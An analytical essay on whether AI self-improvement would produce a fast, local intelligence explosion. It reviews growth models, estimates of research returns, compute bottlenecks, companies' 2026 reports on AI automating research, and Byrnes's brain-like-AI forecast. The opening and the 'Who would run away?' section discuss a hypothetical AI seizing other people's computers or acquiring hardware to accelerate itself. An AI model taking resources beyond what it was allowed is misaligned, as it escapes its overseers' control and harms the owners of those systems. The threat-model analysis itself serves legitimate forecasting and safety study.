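In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewriting its own methods was unlikely to improve steadily, because that would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Every gain would feed back into the process that produced it, so he told Hanson that the loop should either "peter out rapidly" or go foom. Computers had improved exponentially while people did the research, he wrote, and it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research.

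He also thought that extra hardware could turn a slow loop into a fast one. In his example, an AI takes over other people's computers and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. This might make self-improvement only ten times as fast, but every later improvement to the AI's code would also run on the extra hardware, and so would be more likely to lead to further improvements.

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI becomes at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He proposed that each side of the argument write down the returns it expects, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Economists have since done something similar.

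### A model of the loop

Most recent models adapt a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI research. On fixed hardware, the amount of AI research labour is then proportional to A, and software improves at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = c·A<sup>λ−β</sup>

- dA/dt is how fast A is rising. Dividing it by A gives a proportional growth rate, such as 10% a month.
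- c is a constant that sets the starting pace. It is larger for a team with more hardware.
- λ (lambda) describes how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice the labour makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given amount of labour can achieve.

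Better software therefore speeds up growth by supplying more labour and slows it by using up the easier ideas. The ratio r = λ/β shows which effect is stronger. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

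| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 months | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 3 days | 16 months |

Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, since any other value eventually leads to a slowdown or an explosion. But with r at 0.9 or 1.2, software could improve a thousandfold over several years before the difference became dramatic, so a takeoff could look gradual without the coincidence he described.

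Even with r above 1, takeoff is fast only if the first doubling is short, because all the times in the table are proportional to its length. With r at 1.2, the ten doublings would fit into a month only if the first took less than five days.

The equation can't hold forever, because with r at 1.2 it implies that software becomes infinitely good after 55 months. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) assumes that there is a limit to what a given approach to AI can achieve, and that progress gets harder as software nears it. In this model, the feedback always becomes too weak to sustain itself before software reaches the limit, though a major scientific advance could raise the limit.

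The size of an explosion therefore depends on more than r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model it with three main quantities: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. If software could become only 16 times better than today's, the r = 1.2 explosion in the table would end after 20 months of rapid progress, far short of a thousandfold gain.

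### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses roughly these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which makes r 1.07.

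Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from a study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and another Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
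| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but the number of AI chips in the world has also grown, by about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and chips each counted for half of research effort, his efficiency figure would give an r of about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

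Tadepalli also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. His own model separates efficiency (how much research AI can do per chip on the tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

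An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. Suppose efficiency improved without capability, so that AI did nine-tenths of research tasks instantly but could not do the rest. People would still have to do the remaining tenth, so research would be at most ten times as fast as before. If capability improved without efficiency, AI could do more kinds of work, but the same chips would have to be split among them.

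Tadepalli estimated how fast capability is growing from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He found that capability was probably growing quickly enough, with returns of 3.45, above the required 1. Returns for efficiency were 1.07, barely above the requirement. When he varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from a time when people did most of the research.

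His model could be too pessimistic, since it has no special role for an AI that chooses research directions better than any person. It could also be too optimistic, because it leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

### Experiments need chips

New ideas still have to be tested, and on fixed hardware a million more AI researchers would share the same chips for experiments.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, every hour of research needs a fixed amount of computing, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is above 1, labour can increasingly replace computing. The table shows the effect of multiplying research labour by 1,000 with the same number of chips, assuming labour and computing start out equally important.

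| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote both Forethought papers, published an early formal model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy, centred on computing power. According to Tadepalli, Davidson's model and others like it set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. At these values, the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

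Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for the growth model. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for half of research effort, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

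Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips have become much cheaper relative to staff, so if companies can easily use chips in place of people, they should be buying many more chips per employee. The data were 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

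Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 28% more computing per employee. This suggests that labour and computing can replace each other and that a shortage of chips might not prevent an explosion.

Their second calculation counted experiments instead of operations. A useful test of a new method may have to be nearly as large as the training run of a leading model, and those runs have grown enormously. As a result, a full-sized experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages, although each operation has become cheaper. With this change, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

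The two results were fairly stable when Whitfill and Wu changed the data. With only DeepMind in the data, for example, they were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the first result fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1.

We can't tell from the data which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the share of computing used for research at only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used several times as much for experiments as for final training runs. Getting this ratio wrong wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the error were constant, but it would if the ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result in particular could be badly wrong, because they effectively assumed that the number of full-sized experiments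 each company could run never changed.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The post announcing *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* observes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so an AI could run more of them on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also make the leading AI models more advanced, and if each experiment has to keep up with those models, a company can run no more experiments than before. Eth and Davidson's solution therefore works best if tests well below the scale of the leading models remain informative. One reason to doubt that they do is the evidence that some of the most important improvements, such as the transformer, give most of their benefit at large scale.

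### Waiting for the next model

A new idea often improves an AI only after somebody trains a new model with it. Eth and Davidson consider this a separate obstacle because training from scratch takes months, but they believe there are possible ways around it.

Suppose training takes 90 days and each new model makes training twice as efficient. If developers keep the models at the same level of ability, the next run takes 45 days, the one after that 22.5, and all the runs together take less than 180 days, however many there are. But if they use each gain to train a more capable model, every run still takes 90 days. They can split each gain between shorter runs and more capable models, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

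Burtsev puts a limit on how fast the self-improvement loop can grow. If each improvement leads to R further improvements after a delay of τ (tau), the effect can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research happens during the delay. R works like k, the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. With an R of 1.5 and six months between models, the extra progress from self-improvement takes at least ten months to double. With one month between models, it takes at least 1.7 months.

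Yudkowsky's takeoff of weeks or hours would therefore need an AI that can improve itself without a long training run. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes this point with a rough estimate. An AI that controlled about a million high-end chips, which the essay treats as more than the world's whole stock, could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a day. The essay estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and assumes that each level above that would take ten times as much as the one before. At the high end, the first step beyond human level would take ten days and the second a hundred. At the low end, both steps together would take about a day.

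The world has many more AI chips now, so the same calculation would give shorter times. But it still shows how much hardware a takeoff lasting days would need if self-improvement meant retraining. Some improvements don't require retraining. An AI could write better tools for itself, or find a faster way to run the model it already has. These gains can arrive within hours, but some are tightly limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, a perfect version could only be twice as fast.

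According to the same work, progress in one area might not lead to progress in the others. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. AI might therefore produce a spurt of progress followed by a slowdown.

### What companies reported in 2026

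The feedback loop has clearly started, though nearly all the measurements come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand, to copying short pieces of code from chatbots, to using agents that could write whole files.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. As Tadepalli explains, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by how much time staff spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the figure.

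OpenAI's figures also show a steep rise in its use of agents. According to a company chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the typical OpenAI researcher used almost no paid agent time in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. Over 250 working days that would come to $150,000, less than half of what a junior researcher there earns. Willison guesses the sharpest increase came when staff got early access to GPT-6 Astra. In July OpenAI said the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

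These figures show how much companies use AI, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much AI speeds up their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to calculate the threshold for this acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. If r is about 1, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last.

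Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made programmers more productive overall. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

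The true figure may be lower, partly because programming is only one part of research. The economists also think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, from twice to four times its original level, the gain would have been 19% a point, above the threshold. No published figures show whether this happened. The economists expect the return to keep rising, since more capable models can do more of the work. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

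Two of the paper's authors describe the calculation in a note for METR (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration end early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index up to September 2026 did not rule one out either, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold would look much like ordinary progress at first.

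Forecasters have been more doubtful. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would be three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with an unusually good record gave 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before agents spread rapidly in 2026.

### Who would run away?

A software intelligence explosion would make a fast takeoff possible, but it would not favour a small team. On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers a team can run is proportional to its number of chips. If two teams have equally good software and λ is 1, the one with 100 times the hardware improves its software 100 times as fast. If the larger team took six months to achieve its first doubling, the smaller one would take 50 years.

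Better software could make up for this, but the smaller team would need an enormous lead. In the growth model, the time until software runs away is proportional to 1/(H<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>λ−β</sup>), where H is the amount of hardware. To run away first, a team with a hundredth of its rival's hardware therefore needs software more than 100<sup>r/(r−1)</sup> times as good:

- If r is 3, its software must be 1,000 times as good.
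- If r is 2, it must be 10,000 times as good.
- If r is 1.2, it must be a trillion times as good.

A hundredfold lead isn't enough because the team with better software has already used up more of the easy ideas. These figures assume that both teams work through the same set of ideas, so they might not apply to a team that discovered a fundamentally different kind of AI. They also leave out experiments, which would add to the larger team's advantage.

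The smaller team's AI might try to get more hardware, as Yudkowsky suggested. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that it probably could not get enough. The essay estimates that only about a tenth of the best chips were available to rent, that renting all of them would have cost more than $1 million an hour, and that owners closely monitor the largest systems. An AI that could do valuable work might earn the money, but its owner would then be expanding openly and competing with companies that already had the chips.

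Sharing ideas could also prevent any one team from running away alone. Burtsev shows that a whole field can pass the threshold for self-sustaining growth even when no single developer has. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an explosion by itself, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for every old one, so both accelerate. Hanson expected this kind of takeoff, fast but not local. A secretive team would keep its ideas from rivals, but it would still have to reach the threshold by itself or rely on what those rivals published.

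The largest companies don't have to work with fixed hardware. As their models improve, they can earn more, raise more money and buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a second feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop, because chips and data centres take months or years to build, but it can keep progress going when better software alone can't. A small team working in secret would have no such income and have to depend on software alone.

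## Could a different kind of AI revive the small-team forecast?

A team with few chips could still overtake the largest companies if it found a fundamentally different kind of AI that needed very little hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects something close to this. His essay *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025 and has since added to, is the fullest current defence of the small-team forecast. He argues that:

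1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple, general method of learning exists.
2. Language models lack this method and will never reach superintelligence.
3. A program that had it could learn to think like an adult on very little hardware.
4. Once such a program did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of work would make it superintelligent.
5. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one.

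He thinks this new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he puts little trust in the dates.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He believes the cortex starts out more or less random and learns vision, language and planning in much the same way. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the African savannah. He therefore expects a single AI design to learn any job, as a person can, without anyone developing a special version for it.

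Nobody knows how the cortex does this. There are dozens of theories, but Byrnes points out that simulations based on them have no practical uses today. He concludes that an important learning method remains undiscovered.

Some of his readers think researchers have already found most of it. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The brain can't use the standard method for training neural networks in its usual form, so a familiar method might be hard to recognise there. Another reader, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain, suspected that the cortex works roughly like a language model and that the missing abilities come from other regions. If so, researchers could add the missing parts to a language model, which would favour the companies with the best language models.

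The brain proves that a learner can run on 20 watts and learn from far less text than a language model is trained on. It is weaker evidence that a few people could work out how to build one. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes argues that the design must be fairly simple because the genome is small, but a commenter replied that the genome easily has room for 20 separate innovations, each difficult to find.

### From neurons to a graphics card

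Byrnes explained his hardware estimate in *Thoughts on hardware*, which he wrote in January 2023. He started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed and reduced it in three steps:

- Carlsmith allowed for up to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second between neurons. Byrnes preferred 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, because many neurons have fewer connections than the largest cells in the cortex and most fire only about once every ten seconds.
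- Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes chose 1, because some of what a neuron does resembles very simple logic.
- He then felt comfortable dividing by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a computer chip without simulating neurons.

Byrnes illustrates the last step with two examples. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator to do so. The second example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. Ordinary 25 MHz computers in the 1990s could play its games well enough, but in 2011 a programmer struggled to imitate the console perfectly on a 3 GHz computer, which ran about 120 times as fast.

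These examples show that a hundredfold saving is possible, but not that the brain offers one. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the number. Without this saving, he arrives at a limit of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which he considers very conservative. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming, can do about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient.

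The extra factor of 100 matters much more for training than for running. A card that only matches the brain's speed would need about 20 years to do the computation a brain does in its first 20 years. The table shows how long that computation would take on one RTX 4090 and on ten H100s, all running at full speed. The bottom row uses an estimate by Jacob Cannell, an engineer and critic of fast-takeoff forecasts.

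| Estimate of the brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> (Byrnes, with the extra factor of 100) | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 months | 18 hours |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Byrnes, without it) | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 24 years | 10 weeks |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Cannell) | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,400 years | 20 years |

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes allows that training on a single gaming card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, even a ten-week run on that many chips would cost only about $34,000. His forecast for small teams therefore doesn't depend on the extra factor of 100, though his claim about one gaming card probably does.

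Memory could be a tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. In June 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, because a reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes did not change his headline estimate. Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because of memory, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a few friends could not.

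### Is the brain already close to the limit?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a sudden, enormous improvement in software is unlikely because the brain is already near a Pareto frontier, where a design can't get better in one respect without getting worse in another. Evolution has been testing neural circuits for half a billion years and has reached similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers have found many of the same solutions. A method thousands of times better would have to be very different from all of these and very hard to find.

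Cannell also points to video games, where programmers took only a few years to learn nearly everything each faster generation of hardware could do. No programmer, however clever, is likely to make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari.

One reader asked how this could be right when Einstein contributed so much more to science than an average person with a brain of about the same size. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit. He added that about 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no evidence that any of them was ten times as capable as von Neumann.

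Another reader thought the argument would also have ruled out humans, since it is hard to see how people got so far ahead of chimpanzees if animal brains were already near the frontier. Cannell attributes the human lead to language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, and says this transition can happen only once. His answer explains the human case, but AIs might gain something comparable from copying themselves or directly sharing what they learn.

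Cannell's argument works better against Yudkowsky, who expected AI to use far less computation than the brain, than against Byrnes, whose argument only requires AI to match it. Like Cannell, Byrnes doubts that programmers could easily improve on the brain's basic design. They mainly disagree about how to convert the brain's activity into FLOP. Both start from roughly 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second. Cannell multiplies by 100, because the brain uses only a few of its connections at a time, while graphics chips work best when they do arithmetic on every number in a large block. Byrnes divides by up to 100, because he expects programmers to find a more direct way to do the same work. Their estimates therefore differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

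Cannell's figure is close to the total computation used to train GPT-4, which he regards as an early form of general AI. Byrnes could reply that GPT-4 used a different learning method. Nobody can settle how to convert the brain's learning into an amount of computation until we understand how the brain learns.

### Why has nobody found it?

Christiano argues that investors seldom leave big opportunities untouched. If so, one might object to Byrnes that somebody should have found such a method by now, or at least a weaker version that was already useful.

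Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare, but he points to good ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote despite a $1 million prize. A solution might be short and still take generations to find. Yudkowsky's standard for a major insight was Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect, which looks simple now but came after decades of confusion.

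Suitcases are a poor comparison, because no industry was spending billions to improve them. The mathematical example is better because it shows that effort and reward don't guarantee a quick solution. However, it doesn't show that a small group would find the solution before a large one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger version of the objection in the comments. He expects people to build worse versions of the new AI first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as the brain, so only someone with a large data centre could make it useful. He predicts that large clusters will be automating much of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change less abrupt and give the owners of those models an advantage.

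Byrnes expects combining the two to be harder than that. A language model that often sees people say something in a certain situation learns to say it too, whereas a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means. He thinks making a brain-like AI imitate people more would hinder its understanding. Greenblatt replied that people also learn from one another, and that developers could probably find some way to use all that human text.

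This disagreement matters because an early version that needs a data centre would give the large companies a year or more to take the lead.

### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes does not think inventing the new method will be easy. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work that remains once the AI can do something important that language models can't. Until then, he expects the method to be an obscure research topic with perhaps a few commercial uses.

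Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human player, but little more to make it far better than any human. He thinks a brain-like AI would also have many easy ways to improve. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Byrnes expects all this to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week.

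AlphaZero progressed with little extra research, but it needed a lot of hardware. Cannell notes that it trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled human play to far beyond it in Go takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A team that had spent its budget reaching human level could not pay for that.

Another commenter argued that evolution builds brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so researchers should get a somewhat better AI from each discovery, with perhaps several years between discoveries. A reader disagreed, pointing out that inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a finished engine one part at a time might not get it to run until the last part is in place. This comparison supports Byrnes more if researchers copy the brain closely than if they reinvent its method through trial and error,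 as they have usually done in AI.

Even 30 person-years is a short project for a large company. Ten people would need three years, while 1,000 researchers would need 11 days if they could divide the work perfectly, which they couldn't. A company that noticed the first impressive results could also test many versions at once on its own chips. The small team therefore needs the large companies to ignore its method until it has almost finished. Byrnes expects the method to look irrelevant for a long time, so they might ignore it. But he also expects the researchers to publish their early experiments openly, so other groups would have most of the same information.

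Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 3% that a group with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built a powerful AI. He thought a sudden jump in AI was more likely, giving a 10% chance that one worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI could fully automate AI research.

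### Will language models stall?

Byrnes believes language models will never reach superintelligence. He says he won't argue for this, but he explains part of his reasoning. Language models get most of their ability from imitating text, so he expects them to have trouble going far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

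He also proposes testing whether language models can start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this without help from a more intelligent being, but he predicts that language models never will.

The models had not done so by October 2026, but AI companies reported that the models were doing far more programming and research than when Byrnes wrote. The models also became much better at ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Solving each puzzle requires working out an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples, which is close to the ability Byrnes thinks these models lack. Grok 4 scored 16% in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

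These results make an early stall less likely. They don't prove that progress will continue, because solving a puzzle is much easier than running a company for years, and developers can train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. Only success would disprove a prediction that the models will "never" succeed. In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes maintained that the long series of improvements to language models reflects their need for data and computing power, and is little evidence of how long a brain-like AI would take to develop.

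A better kind of AI could exist even if language models don't stall, but a small team would be less likely to find it first. If language models become good researchers, the companies with the most copies can use them to search for new methods. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever be more than useful tools for this search. He also isn't sure he would care if they found the method themselves, since he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards, but the small-team forecast depends heavily on who finds it.

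Cheaper hardware helps small teams. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a training run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly the computation he thinks a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Many more groups can now afford experiments on that scale than when Yudkowsky made his forecasts.

### What tiny models can do

The best recent example of a small project beating much larger ones is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal and describes in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as some leading language models. She is the only author of the paper, which won first place in the paper awards covered by *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

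A language model writes its answer in order, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. TRM starts with a rough guess at the whole answer and keeps a set of working notes beside it. A small network revises the notes several times, then uses them to correct the answer. It does this for up to 16 rounds, which lets a tiny network carry out a very long calculation.

Training for the ARC-AGI puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which would cost around $600 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek-V3 used nearly 10,000 times as many chip-hours. *Less is More* is the source for the 2025 scores, except for the comparison with later models.

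| Program | Year | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| TRM | 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Simplified TRM | 2026 | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Not published | Not given | 92.5% |

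The comparison isn't exact, because TRM's scores are for publicly available puzzles and different developers may have used different sets. But it shows that a better method can sometimes make up for an enormous difference in size, which is what Byrnes's forecast requires.

However, TRM is much less general than the models it beat, and can't hold a conversation or write a program. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each ARC-AGI puzzle by changing its colours, rotating it or moving its shapes, and TRM learned a separate set of numbers for each copy. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes this as training from scratch on the competition's own tasks. The 2024 entrants instead adapted models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, already trained on other data.

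The design doesn't transfer easily between puzzles either. The version that solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes. Making the network deeper also lowered its Sudoku score, apparently because it began to memorise the 1,000 training puzzles. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to be as flexible as a person, who can learn to solve both Sudokus and mazes with the same brain.

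Later work has made tiny models excellent at some puzzles, but they still trail the best language models on ARC-AGI-2. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's separate answer and notes with a single memory that has fast-changing and slow-changing parts. Given more time, their version solved 96.7% of the Sudokus, but it scored only half a percentage point more than TRM on ARC-AGI-2. They also cite a larger recursive model that scored 16.0% after longer training. Over roughly the same period, the best language models went from 16% to over 90%.

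TRM is therefore good evidence that one person with a few chips can find a better method for a narrow problem. If small projects like it were leading to general intelligence, their advantage should extend to more kinds of tasks as researchers improve them. So far, large language models have instead overtaken them, even on the puzzles that made them famous.

### Companies looking for new methods

Some researchers who doubt that larger language models are enough have started companies to look for something better. The best known is Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others in June 2024. It had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion in total.

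He told Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research", in which new ideas would matter more than making models larger. He pointed out that neither AlexNet nor any experiment in the transformer paper had used more than 64 graphics chips. He thought researchers need a fair amount of computing power to test an idea, but not the largest amount in the world. He also argued that his company had more computing power for research, relative to larger rivals, than its funding suggested, because those rivals spend so much on serving customers.

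The company has a small staff but a lot of money. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 times as many as Byrnes thinks a team might use. Its investors evidently believe that a small group can still find something important, but the size of their investment suggests that they don't expect it to do so on ordinary hardware. If Safe Superintelligence succeeded, it would support the claim that a few people and ideas are enough, but it wouldn't show that they could succeed with modest hardware.

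### Could governments limit small numbers of chips?

If a few chips are enough to train a superintelligence, rules that apply only to giant data centres won't stop someone from building one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They propose such a low limit because nobody knows how many chips would be safe.

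MIRI researchers published a draft treaty later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require countries to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would also restrict research into more efficient AI methods.

Whether these limits would be low enough depends on how much computation the brain does. On Cannell's estimate, 20 years of human learning takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The treaty would ban a training run that large, and 16 H100s would need more than 12 years to finish it anyway. On Byrnes's estimate without the extra factor of 100, the run would be well below the treaty's threshold for a ban and would take those 16 chips less than seven weeks. The restrictions on research would then matter more than the limit on chips.

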